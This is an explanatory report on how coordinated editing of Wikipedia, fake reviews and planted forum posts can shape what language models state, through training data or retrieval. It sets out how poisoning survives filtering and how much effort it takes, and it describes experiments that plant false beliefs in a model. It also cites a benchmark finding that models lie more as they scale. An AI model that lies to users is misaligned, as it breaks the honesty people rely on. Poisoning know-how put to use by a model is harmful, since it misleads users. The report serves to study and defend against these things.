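# Coordinated manipulation of Wikipedia, reviews and the open web to change what AI models assert

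## How text written by volunteers and strangers becomes a chatbot's answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of what they can state about the world from text that people have put on the web. Many also search the web while they answer. A good part of that text comes from community-curated sources, which members of the public write, rate or correct, such as Wikipedia, review sites, forums and the comments under news stories. Anyone who can write there has some chance of changing what a chatbot later asserts. In coordinated manipulation, several accounts or sites secretly work together to change a source's content. *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues, 2026) lists states, cybercriminals, corporations and small-scale hackers among those with preferences about what models should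 output.

Suppose a company called Brennick sells an electric kettle, and a competitor wants people to believe, falsely, that the kettle releases nickel into the water. The competitor pays an agency, which adds a sentence to Brennick's short Wikipedia article, posts some worried reviews and starts a forum thread where three sockpuppets (accounts run by one person pretending to be several) agree with one another. Months later, a shopper asks a chatbot whether the Brennick kettle is safe. The nickel claim can reach the answer through the model's training data or through a search the model runs when the shopper asks.

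### Through training

Training data starts with a crawl, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves a copy of each page it finds. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away a huge archive of these copies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of attempts to sabotage AI training, names Common Crawl as the source of three well-known training collections, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. A single capture of the kettle thread could therefore end up in otherwise unrelated models.

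Most of a crawl never reaches a model. The Allen Institute for AI documents what gets removed in unusual detail because it releases its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) started with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering out spam sites, very short or very long pages, repetitive pages and pages without English text left 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion, about one document in 26. Someone who posted a thousand identical pages about nickel would have only one left after this stage, but might well keep more if each page were worded differently.

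A small classifier then scored each remaining page for quality. The team dropped the lowest scorers and repeated the best pages up to seven times, so a false sentence that appears once on the web can appear several times in the training data if its page is well written. None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Some developers do try to check. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model rates every document on several scales, including factual accuracy. Such a filter would probably work poorly on claims about a kettle that hardly anyone has written about, since the rating model has little to compare them with.

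Whatever survives goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast corpus. Olmo 3 was pretrained on almost six trillion tokens, or word fragments. If the words "Brennick kettle" are often followed by something about nickel in the corpus, training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that continuation more likely. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage of training on selected material. This material included community-curated text again, as question-and-answer sets generated from Reddit and Wikipedia, which made up almost 9% of the total.

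The last stage is instruction tuning, which trains the text predictor on example conversations to turn it into an assistant. It usually includes further rounds that reward preferred answers. The example conversations mostly shape how the model answers. They are unlikely to mention the kettle, so they probably won't correct what the model has learned about it. When the shopper asks, the model produces the nickel claim from its parameters, with nothing to show that it came from the forum thread.

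### Through search

Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model. Google describes the steps for its AI answers in a guide for website owners. The model first turns the question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. The shopper's question might produce searches for kettle recalls, nickel limits and Brennick reviews. Google's ordinary ranking then picks pages from its search index, the system looks through them for relevant details, and the answer appears with links. To affect the answer, the planted thread has to be in the index, rank high enough to be picked, and contain something the model uses, but it doesn't have to get past any training filter.

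In its guide for site owners, Google says that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web is less helpful than it might seem, because its ranking favours quality content and its other systems block spam. The guide gives no figures to support this.

Both routes fall under data poisoning, which means placing text in training data or retrieved documents to change a model's behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term more narrowly, for attackers who control part of the training data. It treats tampering with pages that a model reads at run time as a different capability, "resource control". The agency is mainly concerned about hidden commands in those pages, which can work because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The kettle thread contains an ordinary false statement rather than a command, and nothing in its form shows that it is false.

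### Where there is little else to read

The agency chose its target well, because almost nobody writes about Brennick. A data void, a term from work on search engines, is a topic with so little reliable text that unreliable text dominates what can be found. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, in a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Searches for it returned mostly machine-generated pages of the kind that exists for every town in the country, and Bing's logs for February 2018 showed that almost no one was searching for it. Golebiewski and boyd judged, without testing it, that some new pages and a little search optimisation could get a website onto the first page of results.

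Voids can also open overnight. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, according to Golebiewski and boyd, posts on Twitter and Reddit tying the gunman's name to the left-wing label "Antifa" had reached the front page of search results and prompted a Newsweek headline that repeated the association.

Chatbots show the same unevenness. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. When asked about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered at length, every chatbot except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. The failures involved obscure stories with little credible coverage. Ferentinos and colleagues point out that text planted in such a void can enter a model through scraped training data as well as through live searches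 on breaking news.

### Why developers use sources that anyone can edit

Developers have good reasons to include such sources, though leaving them out would be simple. Wikipedia covers an enormous range of topics in fairly consistent prose, with citations, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The AI Alliance, a consortium of companies and universities, also cites its community oversight and its coverage of more than 300 languages, often written by native speakers. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Wikipedia calls for fair licensing as AI companies rely on its content*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, claims that answers become significantly less accurate when developers try to omit Wikipedia. This claim deserves some caution because the foundation was asking for payment at the time. Wikipedia makes up well under 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining text, but it also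 matters for retrieval because it is one of the top sources in Google's results, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

The open editing that makes Wikipedia good also lets the agency in. About 250,000 volunteers write, edit and fact-check the site, according to a Reuters story, *Wikipedia Monetizes Content with AI Training Deals*. Any of them can delete the nickel sentence, and on a busy article somebody probably will. But on the English edition, the sentence normally goes live before anyone checks it. Software can hold edits back until a reviewer accepts them, but The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, puts its use at about 0.06% of English articles and nearly all German ones. Protection on the English edition therefore depends on somebody watching the page, and a short article on a kettle maker may have no regular watchers. Forums and review sites are less protected still,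 because a reader can vote a post down or report it but cannot rewrite it.

### Wrong without lying

The chatbot that warns the shopper about nickel is wrong, but it is not lying. A model is truthful to the extent that its assertions match the facts, and honest to the extent that they match what it internally represents as true. *Truthful AI* (2021) set out this distinction early on, and *Representation Engineering* (2023) adds that an honest model must believe what it asserts, whether or not it is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from football, in which a linesman mistakenly signals offside and the referee passes the call on in good faith. The referee is honest but not truthful. In the kettle case, the planted thread is like the linesman's signal, except that it is deliberately false.

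*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's accuracy and honesty separately. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it states something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it. To find the belief, the researchers asked neutral questions several times and counted only answers that stayed consistent. They got the statement by asking in a setting that rewarded a falsehood. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The misled chatbot would pass the honesty test because it believes the false claim it gives the shopper, so training it to be more honest would not correct the nickel claim.

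*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training can make a model "believe" a planted claim. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all supported one false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They then asked questions that touched the claim only indirectly, warned the model that it had learned something false, and set another model to argue against it. Plausible falsehoods mostly held up, and inside the model they looked much like things it had learned in the normal way. Blatant ones, such as a wrong law of gravity, gave way easily. When the researchers only wrote the claim into the prompt, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Forty thousand documents is a very large number for a single claim, so the experiment shows what a successful plant would look like but doesn't measure how often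 one succeeds.

Retrieval complicates the question of honesty a little. A model may repeat a claim from a web page that conflicts with what it learned in training. It would then be honest to write "a forum post claims", but not to state the claim as fact. In the case of the Brennick kettle, the model learned nothing in training that the page could contradict.

### Three measures of effort

People who call it easy or hard to poison a model often have different quantities in mind: how much text someone has to plant, what share of it reaches the model, and how much it changes the answer.

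On the training route the share has a name, inclusion probability: the chance that a piece of planted text ends up in a finished training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, break it into a product:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it, and the text is captured if it is still there after the crawl and the conversion to plain text. The inclusion probability, p, is the chance that a page is injectable, the planted text is captured, and the text then survives the developer's filters. If n planted documents have to be in the training set before the answers change, the planter must attempt about n/p pages. With made-up values of 100 for n and one in a thousand for p, that is 100,000 pages, and halving p would double that. For retrieval,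 a page must enter the index, rank for the search and supply something to the answer.

A campaign's effect on a chatbot's answers has to be measured against a baseline. If the chatbot warned about nickel in 2 conversations out of 100 before the campaign and in 30 afterwards, the campaign raised the rate by 28 percentage points. Without the baseline, the 30 could be mostly ordinary error. Researchers also measure subtler changes. Graf and colleagues check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a sentence that favours one company than to the same sentence with a rival's name swapped in. This detects a bias too slight for any user to notice, and the result should not be read as a percentage of false answers.

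### Speed, persistence and correction

Text reaches a model slowly through training. Olmo 3 appeared in late 2025 with web pages from no later than December 2024. Its separate copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, so that copy contained no later edits, including corrections of false sentences already in it. Other developers work faster. The *JoyAI-LLM Flash* report came out in April 2026, and the model's crawl data ran to October 2025. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, companies that pay for Wikipedia's commercial service can get daily snapshots and a live stream of revisions. Both bad edits and their reversals therefore reach those companies sooner. When a chatbot searches the web, a planted page can affect its answer as soon as the search index includes that page.

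Once the nickel claim is in a model's parameters, deleting the forum thread does not remove it. NIST distinguishes exact unlearning, which is retraining from scratch or from an earlier saved state, from approximate methods, which adjust the parameters to reduce the influence of particular records. Exact unlearning takes a lot of computing time; pretraining Olmo 3's larger model took about 47 days. Both approaches require knowing which documents were bad, and NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

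Retrieval is easier to repair, since removing a page or blocking a site takes it out of later answers. But the same claim can still reach chatbots through other sites. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, but still repeated the same false stories from other propaganda outlets. A thread that a chatbot finds by searching today also becomes a candidate for the next model's training data if it is still online when the next crawler comes through.

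## Covert editing campaigns on Wikipedia

The agency hired against Brennick could add its sentence about nickel to the kettle maker's Wikipedia article in a minute, but keeping it there would be harder. Any reader can delete the sentence, the page history shows which account added it, and anyone can look up that account's other edits. The campaigns exposed so far mostly relied on posing as ordinary editors or outnumbering them.

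### How a slanted edit survives

An account with a long editing history attracts less suspicion than a new one. It can also edit more pages, because English Wikipedia restricts certain sensitive topics, including Israel and Palestine, to accounts with at least 500 edits. The Insider's *Wiki Wars* describes an editor who qualified by changing "LGBTQ" to "LGBTQ+" in several hundred articles. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia*, a study by Miller, Smith and colleagues for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that tracks extremism and disinformation, describes a slower, hypothetical strategy. A state could support people who have no visible link to one another, make useful edits for years, and then stand for positions of trust.

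The sentence also needs a source, because Wikipedia requires claims to rest on published work that its editors consider reliable. An unsourced statement about nickel would probably not last. One of Miller and colleagues' interviewees said that paid editors commonly pay a low-quality news site to run an article, which they then cite. Dmitry Khomak, who created a Russian encyclopedia of internet culture, overstated the problem when he told The Insider that moderators can do nothing about coherent text with linked sources. An editor can obtain a cited book and read it, but few volunteers will do so to check a claim about a kettle.

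Editors vote on which sources count as reliable, and each language edition keeps its own list. The Persian edition cites Iranian state media heavily. A group that wins a vote makes its preferred outlets acceptable throughout that edition.

Using several accounts can make a manipulator harder to detect. Miller and colleagues quote an administrator who noticed two accounts that both wrote about airports, plane crashes and politics but hardly ever edited the same article. One had edited the page on the iPhone 12 and the other the pages on the iPhone 13. The administrator suspected that one person had split their edits between the two accounts to avoid scrutiny. Extra accounts also help in disputes over wording. English Wikipedia normally forbids an editor to undo others' changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours, but an editor can double that limit by secretly using a second account.

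Editors are supposed to settle disagreements on the article's talk page, where the outcome depends on who takes part and who persists. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the European Union's diplomatic service, describes campaigns that exhaust their opponents with procedural complaints and prolonged argument. If an administrator then locks the page to stop the fighting, whichever version is live at that moment stays in place. Miller and colleagues' interviewees also reported harsher methods, including leaks of personal information and harassment of editors' relatives.

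In a small language edition, a group can also win the administrator posts, since a few dozen votes may be enough to elect an administrator. Administrators can block accounts, delete articles and lock pages.

### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

A small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right accounts of history. For example, between 2017 and 2020 its article on Jasenovac, a camp where Croatia's wartime fascist regime murdered prisoners, called the site a "collection and labor camp" and gave death tolls claimed by known deniers the same weight as historians' figures. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

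To find out how this happened, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill interviewed 15 people for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), most of them editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions or volunteers who work across all languages. The Croatian edition's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007. For a time, one of the administrators who replaced them was practically the only active "bureaucrat", the role that appoints other administrators. Another administrator installed friends as administrators and two more as checkusers, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and so detect sockpuppets. According to one interviewee, one of these checkusers later fabricated data. The group agreed its positions in private chats, used sockpuppets to swing elections and blocked critics. The edition had no written procedure for removing an administrator.

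The Serbian edition was about as tempting a target, but it held out. One of its founders described giving administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month, which produced a mix of liberals and right-wingers who watched each other. Voters in its elections needed some recent edits and an account at least three months old, so newly created sockpuppets could not vote. Kharazian and colleagues credit this combination of openness and formal rules. This is plausible, but it rests on people's memories of two editions, and the Serbian one also had more active editors, about 318 a month compared with 181.

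Editors had complained about the Croatian administrators since about 2007 (Smallbones, 2021, *Croatian Wikipedia*), but volunteers from across Wikipedia's languages did not ban the leading administrator, who had run about eighty sockpuppets, until November 2020. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, the Wikimedia Foundation itself became involved when he was found to be using such accounts to sway discussions and elections. A Foundation official admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand" some of the risks.

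Nobody has shown that the Croatian state was involved, and in 2013 the education minister advised students not to use the site. Kharazian and colleagues attribute the takeover to a mix of ideological and personal motives. They list similar complaints about the Azerbaijani, Chechen, Hindi and Japanese editions.

### The bans in China and the Middle East

In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users of the Chinese edition and stripped another twelve of their administrator rights. All were connected with Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group that claimed about 300 members. The Foundation had been investigating for nearly a year and said it acted when it learned of credible threats to volunteers' safety. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) cites earlier reports that users had canvassed outside Wikipedia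 to get mainland administrators elected. The outlet had previously revealed that some mainland editors discussed reporting Hong Kong editors to the city's national security police.

Miller and colleagues treat this as the clearest sign of a concerted attempt by a state to change Wikipedia. The Foundation was more careful. Its vice-president, Maggie Dennis, told BBC News (*Wikipedia blames pro-China infiltration for bans*) that controlling content was one of the group's aims, but that she had no information that would lead her to point at the Chinese state. State direction in this case is therefore a suspicion. The group accused the Foundation of slander. A mainland editor quoted in The Signpost said that the government had never admonished any Wikipedian they knew, and that the Foundation had now done what the government had not managed.

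In December 2022, the Wikimedia Foundation banned 16 users from the Middle East and North Africa who, it said, had close connections with "external parties" and had edited in a coordinated way to advance those parties' aims. It did not name the parties. *Coverage of 2022 bans reveals editors serving long sentences in Saudi Arabia* (Kolbe and JPxG, 2023) counts ten users from the Arabic edition and six from the Persian one. Seven of the ten were among the Arabic edition's 26 administrators.

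A month later two human rights groups, DAWN and SMEX, announced that the Saudi government had recruited Wikipedia's top administrators in the country as agents. The Foundation replied that its investigation had not found this. DAWN's release contained plain errors, such as describing all 16 as Saudi administrators. In an update in *Saudi Arabia Government Agents Infiltrate Wikipedia, Sentence Independent Wikipedia Administrators to Prison*, DAWN objected that the Foundation had denied infiltration only in general terms and had kept its findings secret. The Foundation's account seems inconsistent to Kolbe and JPxG, since it mentioned outside parties that endangered users but would not say who they were. Three of the four founders of the Foundation's official Saudi affiliate were among those banned. All this makes it reasonable to suspect Saudi direction, but no published evidence proves it.

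DAWN had linked the bans to the imprisonment of two Saudi contributors, Osama Khalid and Ziyad Alsufyani. The authorities arrested both men in 2020 and later sentenced Khalid to 32 years and Alsufyani to 8. The Foundation says the bans and the imprisonments are unrelated.

The ban also weakened the edition it was meant to protect. The Arabic community voted 38 to 2 to condemn the ban, and said it had lost 30% of its administrators and two people who ran its automated tools.

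### Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic states

Miller and colleagues examined a single article, the English page on the Russo-Ukrainian war, which 1,766 users had edited 7,905 times by March 2022. Wikipedia had since blocked 89 of those users for various reasons. Three were malfunctioning bots. Of the remaining 86, 41 had been blocked over suspected sockpuppetry or similar abuse. The 86 users had made 681 edits to the page. Analysts found links to state-affiliated media in 22 of these edits and judged that 16 matched Kremlin narratives, for instance by casting pro-Western accounts as less objective.

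That is about 2% of what the blocked editors did on the page, and the method for finding it is rough. A search of the 86 editors' other work for the same kind of link found the most matches in a list of traffic collisions, so people evidently cite state media for ordinary news too. The study also did not compare these editors with ones who were never blocked, and it does not show that anyone was working for the Russian state. It did find one promising lead, an unregistered user, still unblocked, whose edit matched a known sockpuppet's almost word for word.

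Other researchers interviewed experienced English Wikipedia editors and also found no evidence of a state operation around the war, although the editors reported disruptive accounts on both sides. Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues (2025) cite those interviews in *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork*, which examines what pro-government editors change when nobody can revert them. In June 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, launched Ruwiki, a copy of Russian Wikipedia that its editors then altered to comply with Russian law.

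Trokhymovych and colleagues compared more than 1.9 million Russian Wikipedia articles with their copies on Ruwiki. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, but those articles drew about 14% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Roughly 44% of the changes concerned the war in Ukraine. Editors listed occupied Ukrainian towns as part of Russia, removed words such as "invasion" and trimmed references to sanctions. Much of the rest was minor, such as new templates and age labels. The data run only to September 2023 and leave out newly written articles.

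About 53% of Ruwiki's edits were made on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. This may mean that paid staff do much of the editing, though the researchers note that Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may simply live in more time zones. Ruwiki operates openly, and its founder, Medeyko, said it aimed to follow Russian law, so it is the only case here in which the influence of a state's rules is beyond dispute. He has also announced plans to use the site's text to train language models.

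The reports from Estonia in January 2026 are much harder to judge. The journalist Ronald Liive found that one user had changed the birthplaces of nearly 600 Estonians on English Wikipedia from Estonia to "Estonian SSR, Soviet Union". According to ERR News' *Estonian volunteers struggling to protect Wikipedia from Russian propaganda*, the user once kept editing for 21 hours and 40 minutes. The wording matters a great deal in Estonia, which regards the Soviet period as an illegal occupation during which the republic never ceased to exist. Robert Treufeldt, who chairs Wikimedia Estonia, suspects a wider influence campaign, and EUvsDisinfo attributes the edits to "Kremlin-aligned actors".

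The user was applying a decision other editors had already made. *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) reports the Foundation's answer that volunteers had reached a consensus over six weeks. *А Ринкевич родился в СССР!* (bb.lv, 2026), a Russian-language article from Latvia, relays Latvian Radio's findings on that consensus. Nineteen users took part in the discussion, which opened in October 2025, and people from the Baltic states appear to have been in the minority. The man who opened it had written in 2023 that he was born and raised in Moscow. Baltic editors who restore the old wording now have their changes undone very quickly, with a link to the discussion.

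A birthplace in Moscow is poor evidence of a government operation, and no one has produced better evidence. The case is also a poor example of planted falsehood, because the two versions differ over how to describe an occupied country, not over where anyone was born. But it shows that nineteen people can settle the wording of hundreds of biographies, so a campaign to get a similar result would not need many accounts.

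Russian Wikipedia has had a proven case of coordinated editing on a similar scale. The Insider reports that 24 users set up a private mailing list in 2009 to coordinate their edits on the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan. According to a veteran editor, some had links to Azerbaijan's Academy of Sciences, but those links do not show that the government ran the list.

### The accusation about articles on Israel

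In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, accused about 30 editors of working together for a decade to slant English Wikipedia against Israel. The ADL counted more than 1.6 million edits by the group to articles on Israel and Palestine. The group was far more active than three comparison groups of editors, and its average rose from 25 edits a day to 45 after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Members edited the same articles at about the same time in tens of thousands of cases, and the ADL also reported organised voting on which pages to keep.

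The Foundation said at the time that the ADL's data did not support the report's conclusions. The pattern could arise without coordination, because people who care about the same conflict watch the same pages and react to the same news. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap in their own maps of shared editing does not imply coordination. Organised voting would be stronger evidence if the ADL can show that editors arranged it in private. The ADL is also in dispute with English Wikipedia's editors, who had voted to stop accepting it as a source on the conflict. A veteran editor told The Insider that one of the ADL's proposals, a panel of experts chosen by the Foundation to moderate disputes, was "rather odd" because the Foundation almost never gets involved in content.

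Wikipedia had already acted against some of the people concerned, sanctioning six pro-Palestinian editors and two pro-Israel ones in January 2025. The ADL returned to the subject in October 2026 with *Damage Done* (2026). *Biased Wikipedia edits on Israel, Oct. 7 remain on site* (Stub, 2026) reports that the ADL found coordinated editing had fallen by 95%, but 346 of 382 edits by one banned editor were still in place across six articles. Israel National News' *ADL* adds that the organisation had identified 19 accounts still active, 11 of them new, and called their techniques more subtle and easier to defend under the rules.

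The ADL takes the surviving edits as proof of unrepaired damage, but they could equally mean that other editors looked at the text and found it acceptable. Wikipedia removes editors without systematically reviewing what they wrote. The ADL alleges coordination among editors but has not shown that any state directed it.

### Editing for money

Some companies pay for covert editing. In 2013 English Wikipedia's volunteers linked several hundred suspected sockpuppets to Wiki-PR, a Texas firm that sold articles to businesses. The volunteers banned the firm that October, and in November the Wikimedia Foundation's lawyers sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The following year the Foundation changed its terms of use to require anyone who edits for pay to disclose the employer and the client.

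Orangemoody, a ring of Wikipedia accounts named after one of them, was discovered in 2015. Its operators looked for rejected draft articles about businesses, then offered to get them published if the businesses paid a fee. Volunteers blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles. The operation was commercial, with no sign of a state behind it.

Paid editing continued. Miller and colleagues interviewed a man who described a company on the Ukrainian edition that blackmails editors and sometimes pays them to withdraw a proposal to delete a client's article. He knew of no state operation by the company, but said it works for whoever pays. Other paid editors have become administrators, and most lost the post once someone exposed them. The disclosure rule gives volunteers clear grounds for banning such editors, but does little to help find them.

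### How fast the defences work

Most of the defence comes from volunteers who notice bad edits and revert them, with help from bots that catch crude vandalism. Editors can revert obvious changes within minutes. The Signpost describes a 2019 episode in which an editor changed the opening of the article on Taiwan and another editor undid the change five minutes later. The first editor made the change again and also removed the words "Republic of China". The second editor reverted that too, and after one more exchange the original text was back, 11 minutes after the dispute began. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite earlier research in which Wikipedia's editors quickly found and dealt with many hoax articles.

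Sockpuppet investigations take more work. Any editor can open one by presenting evidence in public. An administrator or a specialised clerk then compares how the accounts behave, and if they are similar enough, a checkuser looks at their IP addresses and other technical data. Miller and colleagues counted 52 checkusers. The case files stay public, and Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, recommends them to journalists as a source of leads.

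Wikipedia also forbids people to recruit outsiders for its internal votes. In June 2026, editors banned Larry Sanger, one of the site's founders, for promoting a proposal to 93,000 followers on X, as Hassan reports in *A Wikipedia founder is barred from editing articles on the site*. Recruitment in a private chat group is much harder to detect than public posts like Sanger's.

Wikipedia has been slow to stop organised groups. The Azerbaijani mailing list operated for about a year. Pro-Russian editors dominated political topics on Russian Wikipedia for nearly eight years after the annexation of Crimea, by one veteran's account, and the Croatian administrators lasted about a decade. These are only the known cases, so their durations are weak evidence of how long a typical slanted sentence survives. Whoever controls a page can also use the fast tools, such as blocks and reverts. The Croatian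 group blocked its critics, and in the Baltic dispute quick reverts protect the contested wording.

### The campaigns nobody has found

Many known campaigns were discovered because something went wrong. An Armenian got into the Azerbaijani mailing list and published its contents. According to the same veteran, a businessman who tried to steer elections to Russian Wikipedia's arbitration committee in 2021 gave himself away by boasting to the press about his influence. Even the Croatian administrators, who succeeded for years, were so blatant that newspapers wrote about them. A careful group that made modest edits with decent sources would leave much less evidence.

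Counting only the campaigns that were caught distorts any estimate of how often such campaigns work. Suppose there were 100 campaigns and half succeeded. If volunteers caught 40 of the 50 failures but only 5 of the 50 successes, the success rate among known cases would be 11% (5 of 45) instead of 50%. The real figures are unknown. Miller and colleagues' study has this problem because it covers only editors whom Wikipedia had already blocked.

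Ordinary editing can also be mistaken for a covert campaign. People who lose an argument on Wikipedia often say that the winners were organised, and some of the campaigns reported in the news may be majorities of editors who agreed without coordinating. The dispute over Baltic birthplaces could be one example.

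## Paid reviews and planted forum posts

A seller who wants praise on a shopping site only needs people willing to post it, whereas a paid Wikipedia editor has to get a slanted sentence past other editors.

### How sellers buy praise

Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private groups on Facebook, Telegram and similar services, as Zhai and Ching explain in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (2026). A recruit orders the product and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the full price and sometimes pays extra. Because the order is real, the reviewer counts as a verified buyer. Fifty reviews of a $25 product would cost the seller $1,250 in refunds, though the seller recovers part of that as sales revenue. The founder of Fakespot, a service that checked reviews, has said that the main buyers of fake reviews are sellers of goods priced at around $15 to $40.

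Very few fake reviews on Amazon attack a competitor, partly because of the cost. To post verified-purchase reviews complaining about nickel, the company in the kettle example would have to buy Brennick's kettles, and Brennick would keep the money. The company would get better value by paying for praise of its own kettle.

Language models have made fake reviews and forum posts almost free to write. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, a 2025 paper on machine-written reviews, found that neither people nor models could tell fake product reviews from real ones. Automating the writing saves an Amazon seller little, because refunds to reviewers are the main expense. It matters more on forums, where people can post without buying anything.

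### How many reviews are fake

Estimates of how many reviews are fake are poor. Fortune (2023) cited reports that put the fake share of Amazon reviews between 15% and 40%. Zhai and Ching looked up 16,644 popular Amazon products on RateBud, a commercial site that grades the credibility of reviews. About 11% of the products had a grade of C or worse, and 3% had D or worse. These figures depend on RateBud's scoring and don't measure the share of reviews that are fake.

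Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged 3% of front-page Amazon reviews to be machine-written (Spero, 2025, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*). This figure doesn't measure how many reviews are fake, because paid reviewers can write without AI and honest buyers can use a chatbot for help.

Shoppers are bad at telling products with fake reviews from honest ones. In a study based on 1,500 products that had solicited fake reviews, participants repeatedly trusted the manipulated products and suspected honest ones, according to UCLA Anderson Review. In a British experiment with 10,000 people, those who saw fake written reviews were 7 percentage points more likely to buy a faulty product, according to Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022).

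Platforms do remove a lot of this material. The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI* reports Reddit's claim that its software catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, but nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many it misses. HKU Business School's *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* warns that manipulated reviews often distort rankings and sales well before a platform detects them.

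### The American rule and its first cases

The US Federal Trade Commission has had a specific rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. A review is fake under the rule if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or misrepresents their experience. Businesses may not write, buy or sell such reviews. They also may not make a reward depend on whether a review is positive or negative, so offering a refund for a five-star review is illegal even if the reviewer loves the product. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*.

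For more than a year, the FTC did little publicly with the rule beyond sending warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases. In April 2026, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement supposed to make children taller. The agency alleged that the company rewarded five-star reviews, had employees post fake ones and used fake social media profiles to praise itself. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over five-star reviews for local repair businesses that did not exist.

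The FTC brought two more cases in October but used the rule in only one, against Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sextortion. The agency accuses the company of paying people to write reviews, including rideshare drivers who photographed its paperwork in different places to make it look as if work had been done there. GovAssist allegedly advertised fabricated reviews of its passport service, but the complaint does not identify who wrote or bought them. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) explains that the rule's ban on fake reviews covers only those who create, buy or sell them, so the FTC relied on its older general power against deception in the GovAssist case.

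The reviews in these cases were aimed at human readers. But the TruHeight complaint treated comments from fake profiles as violations, so the rule could probably also apply to a company that plants forum recommendations for chatbots to find.

### What a summary does with planted reviews

Since August 2023 Amazon has shown AI-written summaries above its customer reviews. Amazon says the summaries use only reviews from verified purchases, but these can include reviews by buyers who later got a refund. According to Zhai and Ching, the software first extracts the keywords that reviews mention most often. It then assesses whether the reviews containing each keyword are favourable, leaving out the other reviews. A small language model turns the result into a paragraph.

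This favours paid reviews, which tend to repeat the same general merits. Zhai and Ching used lists of known fake reviewers and of sellers who bought reviews, and found that a fake review contained 0.40 of Amazon's keywords on average, compared with 0.21 for an authentic one. Products with poor RateBud grades also got more positive summaries than their star ratings would predict, though only by about a tenth of a star. Their sales ranks improved by roughly 20% relative to other products after the summaries appeared.

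The sales result is the weakest of these. Because the study is observational, something else may have helped those sellers in 2023. It is also a preliminary draft, and a poor grade suggests manipulation without proving it. However, the two groups' sales had not been drifting apart beforehand, which supports Zhai and Ching's explanation. They also compared products sold by Amazon itself, which rarely buys reviews, with products from other sellers. The other sellers' summaries were more positive, but this difference disappeared for items above $100, where fake reviews cost too much to be common.

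The effect of planted reviews depends on how the summariser handles them. Suppose the Brennick kettle has 20 reviews. Fifteen are genuine and favourable: four praise its speed, four its quietness, four its looks and three its lid. The other five are planted and complain about nickel.

- **Counting:** A summariser that counts verdicts reports that 15 of 20 reviewers like the kettle. One that counts themes puts nickel at the top, with five mentions against four for the next theme.
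- **Sampling:** If the summariser reads five reviews at random, there is a 19% chance that none is planted and a 7% chance that most are. The same page could produce a clean summary on one run and an alarming one on the next.
- **Ranking:** If it reads only the five longest reviews, it may see nothing but nickel, since paid reviews tend to be longer (58 words against 46 in Zhai and Ching's data). Ranking by the age of the reviewer's account might exclude all five.

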